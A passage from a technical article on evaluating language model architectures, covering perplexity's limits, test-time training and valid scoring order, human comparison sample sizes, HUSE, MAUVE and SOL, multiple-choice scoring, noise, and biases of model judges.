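The first four methods store the weights with fewer bits, and the last two delete some of the weights. Perplexity ranked all six correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it ranked GPTQ above AWQ, although GPTQ scored lower on all four question sets. Perplexity still separated mild damage from severe damage, and its absolute rank correlation with the numerical scores is 0.83. It failed among methods with similar perplexities, where a team would most want help choosing.

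Part of the cause may be that GPTQ's compression was fitted to text like that in the perplexity test. Both GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to guide compression, and here the sample came from WikiText, as did the test. GPTQ uses the sample to adjust the weights to compensate for rounding errors, while AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors. When Ye and colleagues replaced the sample with financial task examples, GPTQ gained 3.0 points on numerical questions and AWQ lost 1.0, which left them almost level at about 60.

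The classification tasks were also financial, so a difference in subject can't be the whole explanation. Those tasks mostly compared the probabilities of fixed labels, which is close to what perplexity measures. The numerical questions required the model to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens, in which one early mistake can ruin the result. Ye and colleagues did not report perplexity on financial text, so it is unknown whether a better-matched validation set would have ranked GPTQ and AWQ correctly.

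All six versions have the same architecture, tokeniser and original training, so the study doesn't show how often perplexity misranks different architectures. But it does show that a change to a network can damage one ability much more than another while barely changing its loss on general text, and new architectures change far more than the rounding of weights. The experiment also suggests that designers who tuned a new model on the same kind of text they use to compare it with a baseline should repeat the comparison on text that neither model was tuned on.

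### Models that learn while being scored

Some models don't stay fixed during the test. In dynamic evaluation, a technique that predates Transformers, the program cuts the validation text into chunks $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and trains the model a little on each chunk after scoring it:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log q_{\theta_k}(s_k\mid s_{<k})$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the model's weights when it scores chunk $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Test-time training is the newer, broader name for updating a model on the text it is processing.

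The order of scoring and updating determines whether the score is valid. Suppose an unusual surname occurs ten times in a document, once per chunk. The original model gives it a probability of 0.05 each time, and one update raises that to 0.5.

| Procedure | Total loss on the surname |
|---|---|
| No learning | 30.0 nats |
| Score each chunk, then learn from it | 9.2 nats |
| Learn from each chunk, then score it | 6.9 nats |

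In the second row, the model incurs the full loss on the first occurrence and a lower loss on the other nine. Its weights depend only on earlier text, so the probabilities are valid and a decoder could repeat every update. In the third row, the extra 2.3 nats come from training on the first occurrence before predicting it.

Some architectures build a similar process into their layers. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear design whose recall an earlier section examined, looks up the value stored under each new key and writes the difference between that and the new value into its memory. Leaving out the gradual fading of old contents, the update is

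$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t)^{\top}$$

which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\|S^{\top}k_t-v_t\|^2$, with step size $\beta_t$. This memory starts afresh with each new text and works the same way in use as in testing, so an ordinary perplexity score treats it fairly. Updates to the main weights need more care, because an evaluator can carry them from one document to the next.

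The leading Parameter Golf entries did both, as leon2k2k2k describes. They first attached small trainable matrices to the frozen network, scored each chunk of a document before updating the matrices on it, and reset the matrices when the document ended. In a second phase, they trained the main weights on all the documents scored so far, then scored the remaining documents with the improved network. Both phases followed the contest's rule that text must be scored before the model learns from it.

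The gain from updating a model within a document comes from the document's repeated names, vocabulary and style. People who use a model to continue a long manuscript or work through a large code base can benefit too, provided that the product updates the weights as it goes instead of serving one fixed set to everyone. The gain mostly disappears if people send short, unrelated questions. A Transformer can also pick up many repetitions through attention alone, so updating should help most when documents are longer than its context window.

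The gain from the second phase depends on the documents resembling one another. All of Parameter Golf's validation text came from FineWeb, the same collection of web pages as the training text, and the models had trained for only ten minutes, so learning from the validation documents probably served partly as extra training. A deployed model would get the same benefit only if it processed a long stream of similar text and kept what it learned from one user's documents when serving the next, which privacy rules may forbid. A model can also fit FineWeb closely and still fail at other tasks. One near the top of the contest continued news stories far more coherently than OpenAI's baseline, but neither model gave the correct answer when asked for 15 times 13.

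Learning during the test also takes computation. In the contest, the adaptation loop took about 480 of the 600 seconds allowed for evaluation, compared with about 120 for a plain scoring pass. An architecture that adapts should therefore be compared with a baseline that has the same computing budget or uses the same updates. The evaluator can then score both models with frozen weights, with updates that reset after every document, and with updates that carry over from one document to the next. If only the third score improves, a product that starts each conversation from the same weights will get none of the gain.

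## Human evaluation, task scores and other complements

An evaluator can compute perplexity without having the model generate any text. To measure how well the model writes or solves problems, the evaluator has to generate output and then compare it with human text, check it against correct answers, or have people or another model judge it.

### Paired human comparisons

In a paired comparison, a judge reads two texts, usually continuations of the same prompt by different models, and picks the better one. Each model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The score reflects faults that perplexity misses, such as a story that contradicts itself, and it also depends on the sampling settings.

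The number of judgments depends mostly on how small a difference matters. Suppose people prefer model B in a share $p$ of comparisons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the models are equal, an evaluator needs about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p=0.65$, the fraction is 1.38/0.15, or 9.2, and its square is 85.

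| True preference for B | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

This agrees with *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that 100 judgments would detect a 65 percent preference more than 80 percent of the time, and 25 judgments only about 30 percent of the time. Small studies also exaggerate the preference when they find a significant one. With 25 judgments, B has to win at least 18, or 72 percent, for the result to be significant, so any significant win for B overstates the true 65 percent.

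Most published human evaluations are small. Card and colleagues found that 69 percent of 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference used 100 texts or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 texts, could usually detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. For summaries, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that 100 texts would reveal a small difference between systems about 20 percent of the time, and 500 texts about half the time. In translation, detecting a one-point difference in quality takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from perfect annotators, according to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021).

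Cost is a weak reason for small samples of human judgments when the texts are short. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, paid crowd workers 40 cents to compare two continuations of up to 256 tokens. At that rate, 780 judgments cost about $310, far less than training a large model. Long documents take judges much longer to compare.

Several judgments of the same pair are worth less than the same number spread over different pairs, because judges tend to agree. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

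$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Judges who agree on 70 percent of pairs, when they would agree on 50 percent by chance, have a kappa of 0.4. If the correlation between their verdicts is also 0.4, the 300 verdicts from three judges on each of 100 pairs provide about as much information as 167 independent verdicts.

A low kappa can come from careless judges, texts of nearly equal quality or real differences in taste. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports the argument that much of the variation between judges is inherent in judging text, and that evaluators should not try to remove it. Low agreement therefore doesn't invalidate a preference, but it does mean the evaluator needs more judgments.

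### Lost diversity and HUSE

Franca and Tong show that a model can optimize generative perplexity, or any other score given to one text at a time, by always repeating the best-scoring text. This includes scores from people and model judges. For example, suppose people answer a certain message with one of four replies, equally often. A model that always gives the same one of these replies will do as well with human judges as a model that uses all four, because every reply the judges see is a good one.

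Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, designed HUSE to penalise both bad text and lost variety. It asks how well an ideal detector could tell the model's texts from human ones, given equal numbers of each. If people write a text $y$ with probability $P(y)$ and the model with probability $Q(y)$, the chance that a person wrote it is

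$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y)+Q(y)}$$

so the detector needs only these two numbers. The ideal score is twice the detector's error rate, which is 1 if the two sources are identical and 0 if they never overlap. In the example of the four replies, the detector attributes the model's one reply to the model and the other three to people. It is wrong only when a person gives the model's reply, which is one time in eight, so the score is 0.25.

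The model supplies $Q(y)$, but nobody knows $P(y)$, so HUSE replaces it with the average of 20 crowd workers' ratings of how typical the text is. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency. A simple classifier then guesses each text's source from the 16 texts with the most similar ratings and per-word model probabilities. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, and the diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score.

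| Task and temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the sampling temperature made the model's headlines look almost as typical as human ones, but moved its output further from human writing overall. For example, at the lower temperature the model gave almost no probability to the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office".

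Hashimoto and colleagues also criticise the habit of reporting perplexity for a model's ordinary distribution alongside human ratings of its beam-search output. This makes the model's output seem both varied and good, although no single decoding setting achieves both. Comparisons between architectures should use the same decoding setting for all measurements.

A typical HUSE test needs 4,000 ratings for 200 sentences, and its standard error is still roughly 0.06, which is too large to separate two similar architectures. The published tests covered only single sentences. HUSE also needs the model's exact probability for each text, which rules out most diffusion models and designs like CALM. Nucleus sampling is also a problem because it gives many human texts zero probability. Although a low score is good evidence that a model differs from people, a high score doesn't prove that it matches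 them, since a better detector might find differences that the ratings missed.

### MAUVE step by step

MAUVE needs neither human ratings nor model probabilities, so it works for any architecture that can generate text. The evaluator collects perhaps 5,000 human texts and 5,000 model texts. A fixed language model, GPT-2 Large in the original version, turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the human and model vectors together into $k$ groups of similar texts. The evaluator then counts the texts of each kind in each group, which gives a histogram $\tilde P$ for the human texts and $\tilde Q$ for the model texts.

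The program then mixes the histograms in varying proportions, $R_\lambda=\lambda\tilde P+(1-\lambda)\tilde Q$, and plots a point for each mixture:

$$\left(e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

The first coordinate falls when the model writes things that people don't, and the second falls when people write things that the model doesn't. The mixture keeps both divergences finite even if a group contains only human texts or only model texts. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 when the histograms are identical. If human texts fall evenly into two groups and the model's texts all fall into one of them, the area is about 0.28. It is also 0.28 if the roles are reversed, so one can't tell from the score alone whether a model lacks variety or writes nonsense half the time.

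In tests on GPT-2, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, had a MAUVE score of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for ordinary sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. Pillutla and colleagues also compared MAUVE with 3,240 human judgments of web-text continuations. Its rank correlation with how human-like people found each system was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for generative perplexity. The study had only eight systems, all GPT-2 models of various sizes with two sampling methods, so it provides little evidence about comparisons between architectures.

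The choice of embedding model, which produces the vectors, matters much more when the systems being compared have different architectures. Replacing GPT-2's vectors with those of another model, RoBERTa, hardly changed the ranking of the GPT-2 systems. But when Franca and Tong compared diffusion and autoregressive models, changing the embedding model moved one diffusion model from second place to ninth, while changing the formula that compares the vectors made little difference.

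Some embedding models also cover only part of the text. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced the openings of texts with random tokens and found that the MAUVE score did not change, because it uses only GPT-2's vector for the last token. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists popular embedding models that truncate text after 75 to 256 tokens, and shows that weaker embedding models can inflate the score.

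Length can also have a large effect on MAUVE. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, found a MAUVE of only 0.06 between the shorter and longer halves of the same real messages. An architecture that merely stops too early could therefore score very badly.

Small samples make the scores too high. Every model that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and on web text Duo fell from fourth to eighth place as the sample grew. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that rankings stay consistent across sample sizes, but in these results they changed among models with similar scores. The paper's practical advice is still good. It recommends using equal numbers of human and model texts, repeating the calculation on several random samples, and reporting the settings and the standard error.

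A larger sample may not fully solve the problem. For a close relative of MAUVE, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, proved that with $n$ samples the error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{k/n}+k/n+1/k$$

Evaluators often set $k$ to $n/10$, which keeps the first term at 0.32 however large $n$ becomes. Kornhardt and colleagues found that scores under this rule were still changing at 5,000 samples.

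Published scores are therefore rarely comparable between papers. *ELF* (2026), which describes a diffusion model, uses a different embedding model, cuts texts at 512 tokens, and compares about 5,120 generated texts with a million human ones. It also reports the best-scoring configuration for each number of sampling steps.

SOL, the alternative from Kornhardt and colleagues, uses the vectors of all the tokens and measures how far one collection of vectors would have to shift to match the other. It was more stable than MAUVE, and its score changed when they replaced a growing share of the texts with copies of one text. With GPT-2's vectors, its correlation with human-likeness was 0.88 against MAUVE's 0.86, a difference that two neighbouring systems swapping places could produce. With vectors from Dream, a newer model that processes text in both directions, SOL reached 0.95 and MAUVE 0.88. One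 diffusion model with an improved sampler came closer to human web text than the autoregressive baseline (19.0 against 22.2, where lower is better).

### Generated answers and ranked answers

In some task tests, such as GSM8K, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. The scores reflect errors that build up during generation, which perplexity does not measure. They also depend on the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the answer. Small models may score near zero.

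In many multiple-choice tests, the model writes nothing, and the evaluator counts the most probable option as its answer. This is cheap and works for small models, but the result depends on how the evaluator adjusts for length. Take two options with invented log probabilities:

| | "at dawn" | "just before sunrise" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log probability | −4.0 | −6.0 | at dawn |
| Per byte | −0.57 | −0.32 | just before sunrise |
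| Per token, ordinary tokeniser (2 and 4 tokens) | −2.0 | −1.5 | just before sunrise |
| Per token, tokeniser that joins words (2 and 2 tokens) | −2.0 | −3.0 | at dawn |

Choosing the option with the highest total log probability favours short options. Using the average per token can select different options for two models that assign the same probability to every text. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used testing program, leaves out the per-token average for that reason and reports results using the total and the average per byte. Another method subtracts the log probability that the model gives the option without the question, so that an option doesn't win just because it is a common phrase.

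Calibration affects these tests as well. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each position, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the two tokens of option X, and 0.4 and 0.9 to those of option Y. Y has the higher total probability, 0.36 to 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 puts X ahead, 0.35 to 0.30, without reversing the order of the tokens at any position. Two architectures that rank the tokens identically at every position can therefore select different answers because one puts more probability on its top-ranked tokens.

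Reports should average the two kinds of test separately, because SuperBPE and multi-token prediction each affected the two kinds differently, and a single average would have hidden the difference.

### Noise and smoother scores

Since both models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues recommend, uses just those. If such questions make up a share $d$ of the test and the true difference in accuracy is $\delta$, the number of questions needed is about

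$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the example of detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-positive rate. If $d$, the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, is 20 percent, this requires about 1,730 questions, more than the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set.

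Adding questions to a test doesn't remove the noise that comes from training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They also trained 20 models with different random starting weights or data orders. Tests that varied more between those runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of one run, so researchers can use checkpoints to find out which tests are noisy without training extra models.

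They then replaced each test's usual score with the bits per byte of its correct answers. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between models divided by the variation between checkpoints. The last column shows how often two 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the billion-parameter models trained on the same two datasets.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Same order at both sizes |
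|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% |

Small models' GSM8K accuracy predicted the larger models' order no better than chance. Averaging several late checkpoints helped a little more.

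For the last column, the paper ranks models at both sizes by the same score, so the high figures show that small models' answer likelihood predicts large models' answer likelihood, not their accuracy. The models also differed in training data rather than architecture. Answer likelihood is still a kind of perplexity, and the retrieval experiments showed that it can improve far more than accuracy does.

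### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads two texts and picks the better one, or scores a text against written criteria. It costs far less than human judges and can read long documents. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises the evidence. Strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80 percent of the time on general chat, but agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. In one study, some small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. In another, a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge.

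Language models used as judges can favour the text they read first, longer text, and text from their own model family. *PromptOps* (2026) states that choosing a more capable judge doesn't eliminate these biases, and recommends comparing how closely a judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with one another.

A judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer model A's text in 52 percent of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them in 75 percent of the cases where they prefer A and 85 percent of the cases where they prefer B. It then agrees with them 80 percent of the time overall, but prefers A in only 46 percent of comparisons. Collecting more of its judgments would only make the wrong result look more certain.

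*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about real judges. Three of them shared a length bias that a fourth lacked, and the judges' overall agreement with people can hide such differences. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats these biases as calibration errors on particular groups of answers. Its correction reduced those errors on several sets of preferences and made the judge more accurate. However, agreement with people is only as informative as the human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that such agreement means little where people have no settled opinion and their answers depend on how the question is framed.

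LLM judges' preference for familiar text matters particularly when comparing architectures. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work linking judges' preference for their own output to how familiar the text is to them, which suggests that judges may partly reward the same qualities as generative perplexity. Franca and Tong's results fit this: across the 12 trained models, ratings from their best judge, Nemotron, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with generative perplexity, well above their correlation with the human ratings. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third, while people ranked it ninth. Some of the gap may arise because people saw only the opening of each text and Nemotron saw all of it.

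Their four judges also differed in how often they declined to pick a winner, from 22 percent of comparisons for Nemotron to 93 percent for MiniMax-M3. MiniMax-M3 ranked random common words third among 21 sources and the autoregressive model twentieth. An evaluator can test a judge before using it by including obvious nonsense among the texts to be ranked and checking that it comes last.

### A protocol for two architectures

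Ideally, both models have trained on the same data with equal compute. The evaluator decides in advance which uses matter and how large a difference would change the choice, then works from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

| Check | What its result can overrule |
|---|---|
| 1. Test that the probabilities are valid and that no test text was in the training data | Every score based on likelihood |
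| 2. Measure bits per byte on several kinds of text, over several late checkpoints, before and after fitting a temperature | A single perplexity figure |
| 3. Split the loss by token type and distance, with LongPPL for long texts | The average loss, for uses that need recall |
| 4. Measure the loss on correct task answers | The loss on general text, for those tasks |
| 5. Have both models write answers, and compare them with a paired test | Checks 2 to 4 and multiple-choice scores, for those tasks |
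| 6. Generate several thousand texts of equal length and compare them with human text, using at least two embedding models | Any verdict on variety from judges of single texts |
| 7. Ask a model judge, showing each pair in both orders | Generative perplexity, as a measure of quality |
| 8. Ask people, with enough pairs for the chosen difference | The model judge, on quality |

The evaluator skips checks 2 to 4 for models without an exact likelihood, although BrierLM can partly replace those checks. The evaluator can also stop early if one model fails a check that its intended use depends on. For example, if a model meant for searching long contracts can't recall names at check 3, the evaluator doesn't need to run a human study of its prose.

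A later check overrules an earlier one only if it shows a difference larger than its own noise. If 100 human judgments split evenly, a true preference of 55 percent is still quite possible, so an even split can't cancel a clear gain on generated tasks. Nor does a clear human preference cancel a loss of variety found at check 6. The preference may matter more for a tool that gives one answer per question, but the loss of variety should decide the choice for a tool that suggests ten story ideas.

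Suppose a new architecture has 1 percent lower bits per byte but scores 4 points lower on generated mathematics. For a tutoring product, the mathematics result should take precedence, provided the gap persists across late checkpoints and a paired test confirms it. If only the multiple-choice scores fall, the evaluator should first check whether the drop remains with a different length adjustment and a fitted temperature.
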